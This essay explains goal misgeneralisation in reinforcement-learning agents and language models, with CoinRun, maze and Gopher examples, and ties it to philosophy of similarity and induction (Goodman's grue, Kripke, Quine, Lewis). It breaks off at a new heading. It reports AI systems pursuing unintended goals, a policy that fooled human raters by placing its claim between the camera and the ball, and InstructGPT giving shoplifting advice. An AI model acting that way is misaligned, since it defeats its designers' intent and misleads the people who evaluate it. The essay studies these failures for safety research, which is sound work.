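# Goal misgeneralisation and what a trained model treats as similar

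## How a model can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained machine-learning model keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designer did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Most of the clear cases come from simple video games, where a researcher can move one object and watch what changes. The problem is much more general, because no training set covers every situation. A model must treat each new case as similar to some of its training cases and different from others, and it may not group them the way its designer would.

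The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action it tries, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in all of them the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

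Such training produces a policy, a rule that determines the next action from what is on the screen. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in pixels and computes a probability for each possible move. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. When a pattern of activations tracks a fact about the input, such as the position of a monster, researchers call that pattern an internal representation. A feature is any property of the input that a policy could respond to, such as the colour of the coin or the wall behind it. The training distribution is the range of situations that the training cases come from, and anything outside that range is out of distribution.

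Langosco and colleagues then tested their agent out of distribution by placing the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a policy of moving right with random jumps got it in 55.50%. They attribute the gap to the trained agent being better at staying alive, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a replication with ten random seeds and made the coin invisible; the agent's reward hardly changed. The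 original experiment leaves slightly more room for doubt, since that agent missed the coin a little less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for one that could not see it. The coin may have had a slight influence in some runs, but it was clearly not the main thing steering the agent.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". The reward that the designer had in mind defines the intended goal, and the reward that the agent appears to optimise is its behavioural objective.

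"Acting capably" needs some pinning down, and for this they borrow a distinction between agents and devices. A device is a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it, with no aim. Take the path τ that a policy traces through an environment. One can ask how probable that path would be if something with a goal had produced it, averaging over possible goals *R*, and how probable it would be if a device had produced it, averaging over possible devices *d*:

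$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The η terms are prior weights, which measure how plausible each goal or device was before anyone looked at the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and the left-hand quantity exceeds the right-hand one on average. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal, and so an estimate of the behavioural objective.

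*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests this in a small grid world. A path leading competently to the place where the goal used to be was classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. A path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route got 0.07. These results are encouraging, but the paths were built by hand to imitate the two kinds of failure, so they mainly confirm that the calculation can separate clear cases. The paper acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, the behavioural objective was inferred by watching the agent and running further tests.

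Langosco and colleagues took the name "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues, who wanted a definition that would cover any learning system. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, that behaviour can be viewed as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The definition does not require the model to want anything or to have a goal represented inside it.

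The wider scope includes cases with no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables. In each example, the model asks for the unknown values and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour fits the goal of asking the user at least one question first.

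The definitions also disagree about some game-playing agents. One example would be a CoinRun agent that runs right expertly but could not turn round without a great deal of retraining. If the coin were behind it, Langosco and colleagues' definition would count its failure as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is goal-directed and scores badly. Shah and colleagues' definition would count it as a failure of capability, because the agent could not have pursued the intended goal. The real CoinRun agent probably meets Shah and colleagues' stricter definition. Armstrong and colleagues trained a second agent on the ordinary levels, then gave it 100,000 more steps with a reward estimate that favoured the coin, very few compared with the original 200 million. This agent went back for the coin in the same situation where the standard agent had stayed stuck at the wall.

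### Neither incompetence nor a bad reward

Many models simply break in new conditions, which does not count as goal misgeneralisation. One of Shah and colleagues' agents shows both failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a 3D landscape. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the failure was goal misgeneralisation. The agent followed the new bot skilfully, incurring repeated penalties, and scored far below a policy that acts at random.

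Greater competence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a policy that plans by using one learned model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to score them. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the scoring model is biased, they may help the policy reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

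The other neighbouring failure is reward misspecification, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues recount how a policy was supposed to learn from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human supervisors mistakenly rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. In CoinRun, by contrast, the feedback was always correct, since the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

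Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by how the model scores on its training reward. A model that exploits a misspecified reward behaves badly but still scores well on that reward, whereas a model with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the reward that trained it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction between an incorrect specification and an underspecified one.

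The test works well when the reward is a line of code, because anyone can run the code on a new level and check the reward. It works less well when the reward comes from people. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to give informative answers to innocuous questions and did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have approved of the shoplifting advice too, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. A system can also have both faulty feedback and a misgeneralised goal.

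### The same failure as a question of similarity

Training on 100,000 levels did not correct the CoinRun agent because the levels, though highly varied, all had the coin at the end. On each of them, a policy that goes for the coin and a policy that goes for the end do the same thing and earn the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels of this kind non-distinguishing, because they never provide a training signal against pursuing the wrong goal well. Another million such levels would not have helped. This problem is called underspecification, which means that many different models satisfy the training objective equally well. Which of them training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well, and on chance factors such as the network's random starting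 values.

Suppose a new level has the coin halfway along. It resembles the training levels in having a coin to collect, but the coin is in a different place. Under the rule "get the coin", the presence of a coin matters and its position is a detail, like the colour of the background, whereas under "go to the end" the coin itself is a detail. The new level is familiar under both rules, but the part that corresponds to the old location of the reward is the coin under the first rule and the right-hand end under the second.

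A level with no coin would further separate the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end". To an agent pursuing the coin, the level would be unlike anything in training and there would be nothing to do, whereas an agent heading for the end could treat it as an ordinary level. The invisible-coin test comes close to this, and the agent scored about as well there as when the coin was visible. This result shows part of the agent's learned similarity, which is the pattern of which new cases a model treats like which training cases.

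Even "go to the end" is too coarse a description. Training levels ended at a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall or just heading right. Langosco and colleagues built levels where the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it kept going. Each test like this rules out one feature the agent might be following but leaves others possible. In some maze experiments, for instance, the candidates are an object's colour and its shape. Training on some levels with moved coins reduces the failure. It gives the algorithm cases where "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn different rewards.

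The evidence so far has been behavioural. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) even defines intention in terms of behaviour. If an agent would act the same way when someone guaranteed it the coin, it did not intend to get the coin. By that test, the standard CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin.

One can also look for similarity inside the network, by checking which inputs produce similar activations, but this may not match the similarity seen in its behaviour. The CoinRun network had two outputs on top of a shared body: the policy, and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates to states where the character was touching the end wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Yet the passable wall showed that the policy was not aiming for the wall, so the two parts had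 learned to treat different things as similar, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

A network from the same project was trained on mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top-right region. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. In the rest, it often missed the cheese because it headed for the corner. They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids laid over the maze. In 11 of these grids, the active spot moved with the cheese.

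The network therefore had a representation of the cheese's position that affected its choices. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 grids with ones from a maze where the cheese lay elsewhere, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Yet the network walked away from the cheese in many mazes. I think both measurements are sound, but someone comparing the activations would conclude that the network sorts mazes by where the cheese is, while someone watching the mouse head for the corner would conclude that cheese is irrelevant.

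In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) write that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in new environments.

There are three views of what determines which things a learner treats as similar. The first is that nothing determines this until someone specifies in what respect two things are alike. The second is that the world determines it, because some similarities are real and a good learner will find them. The third is that it is determined by how the learner is built. These views disagree on five questions: whether reward and training data settle which feature an agent follows, whether networks and people judge the same things to be similar, what a language model treats a narrow training set as an example of, whether distances inside a network predict how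 it will extrapolate, and whether a designer can make a model use the intended similarity.

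## The view that similarity means nothing until someone says in what respect

The classic statement of this view is *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), a short polemic by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Philosophers kept using similarity to explain how people classify things and predict what will happen next. Goodman thought they often had the explanation backwards, since people may well count two things as similar because they already class them together.

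His main point is that a claim of similarity is incomplete until someone says in what respect two things are alike, meaning the feature or dimension being compared, such as colour or position. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers about whose they are and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. Or suppose one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water dyed bright red with a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but to a thirsty person the two glasses of water are the similar ones.

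Many legitimate concepts are relative in this way. Whether something is moving depends on a frame of reference, and a physicist can complete a claim about motion by stating the frame. Goodman thought similarity was more problematic, because stating the respect in which things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying that a new CoinRun level is similar to the training levels in having a coin only means that they all have coins.

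The seven strictures are denials that similarity can do various jobs philosophers had given it:

1. Similarity does not make one thing a picture of another. Two dimes are very alike, and neither depicts the other.
2. It does not settle which marks are instances of the same letter. A small "a" looks more like a small "d" than like a capital "A".
3. It does not settle which events are performances of the same symphony or runs of the same experiment. For that one needs the score, or the theory under test.
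4. It does not explain metaphor. Every sound is like soft materials in one way or another, so likeness cannot be why people call some sounds soft.
5. It does not account for induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones.
6. Likeness between pairs of things is not enough to define the qualities they have in common.
7. Nobody can measure similarity by counting shared properties.

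The strictures on induction and on counting bear most directly on trained models. Counting comes first here because it underlies several of the others.

### Counting shared properties

Any two things have some property in common, and no two things share all their properties, so neither test separates similar things from dissimilar ones. Goodman argues that we can't rank pairs by how many properties they share either, because every pair shares exactly the same number.

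Ordinary examples point towards this, even though it sounds absurd. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) imagine listing what plums and lawnmowers have in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and neither can hear well. We could extend this list forever, and could do the same with a list of their differences.

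If the number of objects is finite, one can finish counting the properties that any two of them share. The physicist Satosi Watanabe did this in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). He named the result after Andersen's ugly duckling because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof treats a property as the class of things that have it. Suppose there are *n* objects. To build a class, one decides for each object whether it is in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ possible classes, including the empty one. Now pick any two distinct objects, *a* and *b*, and count the classes that contain both. The decisions about *a* and *b* are already made, and the other *n* − 2 objects are free to be in or out:

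$$\#\{C : a\in C \text{ and } b\in C\} = 1\times 1\times 2^{\,n-2} = 2^{\,n-2}$$

Nothing in this calculation depends on which two objects one picked, so every pair shares the same number of classes. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain *a* without *b*, 2ⁿ⁻² contain *b* without *a*, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain neither. (Goodman leaves out the empty class, so he counts one fewer in the last group and in the total.)

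Four CoinRun levels illustrate this. P and Q are ordinary training levels with the coin at the end, R has its coin halfway along, and S has no coin. The four levels form 16 possible classes, including the empty one. P and Q are both in {P,Q}, {P,Q,R}, {P,Q,S} and {P,Q,R,S}. P and S are both in {P,S}, {P,Q,S}, {P,R,S} and {P,Q,R,S}. Each pair shares four classes, even though P and Q look nearly identical and S lacks the only object that ever earned a reward.

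The assumption that carries the result is that all classes weigh the same. Suppose instead that each class *C* has a weight *w*(*C*), and that similarity is the total weight of the classes two things share:

$$s(a,b)=\sum_{C\,\ni\, a,b} w(C)$$

The theorem still holds if every class has equal weight. But if all the weight goes to {P,Q,R}, the levels with a coin, then P is similar to R and not to S. If it all goes to {P,Q,S}, the levels with no coin before the end, then P is similar to S and not to R. Logic doesn't favour either weighting, so some preference among classes has to come from outside the count. For a learner, that preference is part of its inductive bias.

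Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion that all things are equally alike. The philosopher Ben Blumson calls it absurd in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* and considers which of the proof's assumptions to reject. One could question what the proof assumes about infinity, although this is little help to a designer with a finite set of levels. One could also hold that only some classes correspond to genuine properties, which in effect means that the world determines how much weight each class gets.

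A more modest repair is to count only basic features and ignore the classes built out of them. This helps only if it is clear which features are basic. For example, we can describe a red circle, a red square and a blue square by whether each is red and whether each is round. The blue square then differs from the red square in one feature and from the red circle in two, so it is closer to the red square. But we could replace "round" with "matched", where a thing is matched if it is both red and round, or neither. The red circle and the blue square are matched, and the red square is not. The blue square now differs from the red circle in one feature and from the red square in two, so it is closer to the red circle.

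Defining "matched" in terms of red and round doesn't make it a trick, because someone who started with "red" and "matched" could define "round" in the same way, as both red and matched, or neither. Both vocabularies describe the three shapes completely, but which two shapes count as most alike depends on the vocabulary.

### Models that put the weights back

Five years after Goodman's paper, the psychologist Amos Tversky published a formula for similarity that has the weights built in. His contrast model, from *Features of Similarity* (1977), represents object *a* by a set of features *A* and object *b* by a set *B*:

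$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

The first term covers the features the two share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how much a set of features counts in the comparison, and the non-negative parameters θ, α and β weight the three terms. The feature sets contain only what is relevant to the task, so the ugly duckling theorem does not apply.

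The model explains a fact that distance cannot. The distance from one point to another is the same in both directions, but people typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Reversing the comparison in Tversky's formula gives

$$s(a,b)-s(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,\big[f(B\setminus A)-f(A\setminus B)\big]$$

The two judgements differ when α and β differ and one object's distinctive features have more weight than the other's. If α is larger, meaning that people attend more to the distinctive features of the object they are asking about, a less prominent country will seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. As an invented example, suppose the shared features have weight 5, North Korea's distinctive features 1 and China's 4, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, and China's similarity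 to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

Tversky's formula is an advance on saying that similarity is slippery, but much of Goodman's objection still applies, because somebody has to supply the features and their weights before the formula gives a result. Goodman had considered weighting properties by importance, but objected that importance is "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". Tversky found some of this volatility in people's judgements. They tend to ignore a feature that every item in a comparison has, and start to count it again when an item without it is added. Adding a non-European country to a list of European ones can therefore change how similar two of the European countries seem.

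Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, went further and argued that people may not have settled the respects before they start comparing. Volunteers who compared an ambiguous drawing of a pronged figure with another figure tended to see three prongs when the other figure had three, and four when it had four. The order of a comparison can matter for the same reason, since the object used as the standard affects how people see the other one. If this is right, people have no fixed list of features to which Tversky's formula could apply. On their account, though, the process of comparing selects respects systematically rather than arbitrarily, so psychologists can study how it does so.

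Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) rebuilds the geometrical account that Tversky had attacked. It uses a separate space for each respect, such as colour or pitch, instead of one space for overall similarity. The context determines which spaces matter and how much weight their dimensions get. This answers one of Goodman's puzzles, whether middle C is more like the D next to it or the C an octave above. Middle C is closer to D in frequency and closer to the higher C in its place in the scale, so the question has a definite answer once someone chooses the respect.

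Together, these replies show that Goodman was too pessimistic about similarity as a scientific notion. A quantity can depend on context and still have a precise value in each context, and Goodman himself admitted that relativity is not a fatal fault. A psychologist can write down one scale per context and test each one. But we still need to say where the weights come from. In an experiment on people, the instructions and the set of items partly determine them. A reinforcement-learning agent gets no instructions about which respects matter, and its reward may fit several respects equally well.

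Inferring respects from behaviour poses a further difficulty, which Goodman illustrates with three discs. One is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and the last half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Likewise, if tests show that a policy treats three levels alike in every pairing, there may still be no single feature that all three share.

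In *A New Analysis of Quasianalysis* (2007), the logician Hannes Leitgeb worked out conditions under which properties can be recovered from pairwise similarities. One condition is that no property applies only to things that also share a broader property. Even "scarlet" and "red" violate this condition, so experimenters can rarely count on the method. They have to change one feature at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the wall.

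### Grue and the next observation

Goodman argues that it is useless to explain induction by saying, as people often do, that the future will be like the past. His reason is that the future will be like the past in some respect whatever happens.

He imagines measurements of two variables, such as the pressure and volume of some material, that lie on a straight line. The next measurement will be at *x* = *k*. A point on the line would be like the earlier ones in lying on the same line. But a point well off the line would also be like them, in lying on the same curve, because some curve passes through all of the points. One can write such a curve down. If the line is *L*(*x*), the old measurements are at *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, and *y*\* is any value at all, then

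$$P(x)=L(x)+\big(y^{*}-L(k)\big)\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{x-x_i}{k-x_i}$$

passes through every old point, because the product is zero there, and equals *y*\* at *k*, because the product is one there. Collecting more data adds factors to the product and changes nothing else.

The straight line is usually a better guess, but whether it is simpler depends on which variables are plotted. For a gas at constant temperature, plotting pressure against volume gives a curve, while plotting pressure against one divided by volume gives a straight line. Someone has to choose the variables before "the simplest curve" means anything, and that again means choosing the respects in which things are compared.

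Goodman had made the same point with words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so each is evidence for both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

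The usual first objection is that "grue" is a cheat because it mentions a time. Goodman's answer has the same form as the "matched" example. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* that are blue and to things not examined before *t* that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen", and would think "green" was the word that mentioned a time. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

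Goodman called a predicate projectible if observed cases support extending it to unobserved ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents the "grue" riddle as showing that learning by induction requires some such distinction between predicates. Goodman explained the distinction by entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that picks out the same things, to make predictions. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence but conflict about new cases, one should drop the hypothesis whose predicate is much less entrenched. People have long used "green" to make predictions and have almost never used "grue", so they should expect green emeralds.

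Many readers find this disappointing, since it seems to make good induction depend on linguistic habit. Quine (1969) appealed instead to an innate flair for natural kinds, and David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Goodman did not think a deeper justification was available. In his view, people justify rules of inference by adjusting the rules and the particular inferences they accept to fit each other. That is at least consistent with the fifth stricture, where he suggests that standards of similarity may come from inductive practice.

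In CoinRun, entrenchment rules out the goal "get the coin in the 100,000 training levels and avoid it everywhere else", which is artificial in the same way as grue. But it doesn't favour "coin" over "end of the level", the two descriptions involved in the agent's actual failure, because both are ordinary phrases with long records of use, and the training levels supported both. Even where entrenchment does favour one description, it reflects the habits of people who speak the language. The network was initialised with random numbers and has never used the word "coin", so anything entrenched in it would have to come from its own construction and training.

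### Going on in the same way

Talking about rules or goals instead of similarity does not avoid this problem. If we say that the agent learned a rule and applied the same rule in the new levels, we still have to say in what respect the rule is the same. Goodman notes that a sensible response to "Do that again" is to ask whether one should swat another fly or repeat the movement.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known version of the problem. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and tests him up to 1,000. When asked to continue past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. The teacher protests, and the pupil is puzzled, because he thought he was going on in the same way. Pointing back at the old examples does not help, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000" equally well.

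Saul Kripke sharpened this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines an operation called "quus":

$$x \oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every sum this person has done agrees with quus. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic says that they always meant quus by "plus", so the answer should be 5. What fact about them shows that the sceptic is wrong? Their past answers fit both addition and quus. Perhaps they learned to add by counting out marbles, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

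Kripke rejects the most tempting answer, that the person was disposed to say 125 all along, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If meaning were just disposition, whatever they were disposed to say would be correct, and nobody could get a sum wrong. His own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, is that someone counts as meaning plus if their answers agree with other people's often enough, and others correct them when they go wrong. Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein meant this, but the puzzle is hard whether or not he did.

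This view applies only partly to a trained network. Once training stops, the network's weights fix how probable each move is on any screen, including screens nobody has ever rendered, so its behaviour on the next level does not depend on how anyone describes its rule. But the weights do not determine which moves are mistakes, and the definition of goal misgeneralisation relies on that. When the CoinRun agent jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, one can describe it as an agent that competently seeks the end of the level, which makes the failure one of goals, or as a coin-seeker that is bad at turning round, which makes it one of capability. More runs of the same kind would fit both descriptions.

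Langosco and colleagues' probability test does not remove the difficulty, because it needs prior weights on the candidate goals. For two goals *R*₁ and *R*₂ and an observed path τ, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid\tau)}{P(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R_1)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R_2)}\times\frac{\eta_{\text{agt}}(R_1)}{\eta_{\text{agt}}(R_2)}$$

If both goals make the path equally probable, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the priors alone determine the ratio. For example, any path recorded before March is equally probable under "go to the end" and "go to the end until next March, then turn back". A reasonable prior heavily favours the simpler goal. The choice among respects enters through the prior, and we still have to make that choice if we call the result a goal.

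### When "similar" explains something

Taken literally, the view that nothing is similar until someone says in what respect is too strong for trained models. Nobody told the CoinRun agent which features of a level mattered, yet it consistently ran to the right across levels. Training led it to treat levels as similar in particular respects that no person had chosen or stated. This is compatible with Goodman's arguments, which show that neither counting shared properties nor an instruction simply to carry on as before could have produced those respects.

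These objections are much more damaging to claims like "the policy generalised to similar situations", which are common in machine learning. If the only reason for calling two situations similar is that the policy acted alike in both, the claim is circular. It would be just as true of an agent that went for the coin, but different situations would count as similar. Tversky's formula has the same problem if someone fits its weights to a set of judgements and then uses it to explain those same judgements.

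A claim that a model treats two situations as similar explains its behaviour only if someone has identified the relevant respects and their weights independently of that behaviour. They could come from the training data, the network's architecture, its activations, or earlier tests on other levels. They can still be wrong. Someone who relied on the CoinRun critic's estimates would have picked contact with the end wall, and the test with the passable wall would have proved them wrong about the policy.

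## The view that some similarities are real and a good learner will find them

Goodman showed that something has to make some respects of similarity count more than others. On the second view, this can come from the world rather than from a person, because green things have something in common that grue things lack, and a good learner will pick up on it. Experience seems to support this view. People who expected emeralds to stay green have been right every time, whereas anyone who relied on a version of "grue" that switched on any past date would have been wrong about emeralds ever since.

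This record counts against the next version of "grue" only if we assume that it will fail like the earlier ones, which is another induction. But the record still needs explaining. If no respect of similarity were better than any other, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that the ones people use work so well.

### An inherited sense of similarity

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced people's success at induction to an inborn sense of which things are alike. In his main example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle later responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. He argued that some "prior spacing of qualities" must exist before learning can start, because an animal to which all stimuli seemed equally alike could never form a habit. An animal that gave equal weight to every class in Watanabe's proof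 could not form one either, because all stimuli would seem equally alike to it.

Our inborn sense of similarity could still be a bad guide to the world. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that insofar as this sense fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection. He adds that it changes as a person grows up, and that science eventually develops its own standards of similarity. One of his examples is the marsupial mouse, which zoologists class with the kangaroo even though it looks like an ordinary mouse.

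On this account the inborn standards are fallible, since selection favours whatever helped an animal's ancestors in the conditions they met. Quine pointed out that colour, which stands out to people, matters little in physics. The account is optimistic because learners can revise these standards. Zoologists reclassified the marsupial mouse because its anatomy was evidence against the first impression. The CoinRun agent never got evidence against "go to the end", so nothing prompted it to revise.

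### Natural properties and convex regions

David Lewis went further in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He accepted that any collection of things, however miscellaneous, has a property that all and only its members share, but he held that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. On his view, things that share a perfectly natural property really do resemble each other, and these properties are just enough to describe the world completely without redundancy. Mass and charge are typical candidates. Other properties are less natural the longer the definition they need in perfectly natural terms.

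"Green" would need a long definition in the language of physics, but "grue" would need a longer one, because it has to include green, blue and a date. This breaks the symmetry Goodman relied on. Someone who grew up with "grue" might still find "green" harder to define in their own words, but on Lewis's view the definitions that matter are those in the language of physics. Lewis thought there is a correct set of weights *w*(*C*) on classes, whether or not anyone knows what it is.

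Lewis also used naturalness to interpret minds. When behaviour fits several sets of beliefs and desires, he thought we should prefer the set with more natural contents, so the person doing sums in Kripke's example means plus rather than quus. The same rule would supply some of the priors in Langosco and colleagues' test for goals, since "go to the end" is more natural than "go to the end until next March, then turn back". It is much less clear that "coin" is more natural than "end of the level". Both would need long definitions in terms of physics, and neither definition is obviously longer. Lewis also did not explain how a learner would come to favour natural properties.

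Gärdenfors proposed a test that a learner could actually use. In his conceptual spaces, a natural property is a convex region. This means that if two points are in the region, everything on the line between them is too:

$$x,y\in C \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda x+(1-\lambda)y\in C \quad\text{for all } 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

Green is convex because any shade between two shades of green is also green. Grue is not convex if objects are plotted by their hue and by when someone first examined them. A green object first examined one year before the switching date *t* and a blue one first examined three years after it are both grue. The line between them crosses *t* a quarter of the way along, where the hue is still green, so the points just past the crossing represent green objects first examined after *t*, which are not grue. Convexity also helps explain how people learn words from a few examples. If a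 learner stores one typical case per category and assigns each new case to the nearest one by straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex.

The result of the test depends on which axes are used. A grue-speaker could replace the hue axis with one that swaps green and blue at *t*, and then grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors thought that people can't choose their axes freely, partly because some axes are innate. That reason returns to Quine's appeal to evolution.

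Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to rule out the grue-speaker's axes without appealing to anyone's psychology. He starts from an extreme version of the problem. One can define a symbol Ξ that combines all of a theory's laws and write the theory as Ξ = 0, which looks like a single simple hypothesis. He therefore requires a theory to list the quantities it takes to be directly measurable, and requires a measurement of each to give a central value with a convex margin of error. Grue fails this second requirement at the switching date, *t*. If a clock is uncertain by a minute, someone who sees a green stone close to *t* can't tell whether it is grue or bleen, and the possible readings do not form one continuous range.

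Measurability is a real constraint, because it depends on what instruments can do as well as what people can define. It excludes many artificial predicates. But a camera can locate a coin as well as it can locate a wall, so measurability doesn't favour either as the goal in CoinRun.

### How far to generalise

The psychologist Roger Shepard looked for a law of generalisation that would hold whatever dimensions the stimuli varied along. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), he proposed that the probability *g*(*d*) of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance *d* between them, so that *g*(*d*) = e^(−*kd*) for some constant *k*. He found this pattern in data from people and pigeons, with stimuli that included colours and speech sounds.

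Shepard also had an argument for why the curve should have this shape. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. It assumes that the harmful berries occupy a continuous range of hues, but it does not know where the range lies or how wide it is. If the width is *s*, and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, then a berry at distance *d* is also in the range with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is larger than *s*. Averaging over the widths that the bird considers possible gives

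$$g(d)=\int_d^{\infty}p(s)\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

where *p*(*s*) is the probability density for each width, given that the range includes the first berry. If *p*(*s*) = *k*²*s*e^(−*ks*), the integral is exactly e^(−*kd*). Shepard showed that other plausible choices of *p*(*s*) give similar curves. Nothing here depends on the bird's brain, only on the problem it faces, so he expected the law to apply to any creature that evolved to solve it.

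The weak point is that Shepard calculated the distances from the same responses he was trying to explain. His method assumed only that generalisation decreases with distance, so the exponential shape is a real finding. But the distance between two particular stimuli still summarises how the subjects treated them, and the law does not determine which dimensions a new learner will have.

### Natural abstractions

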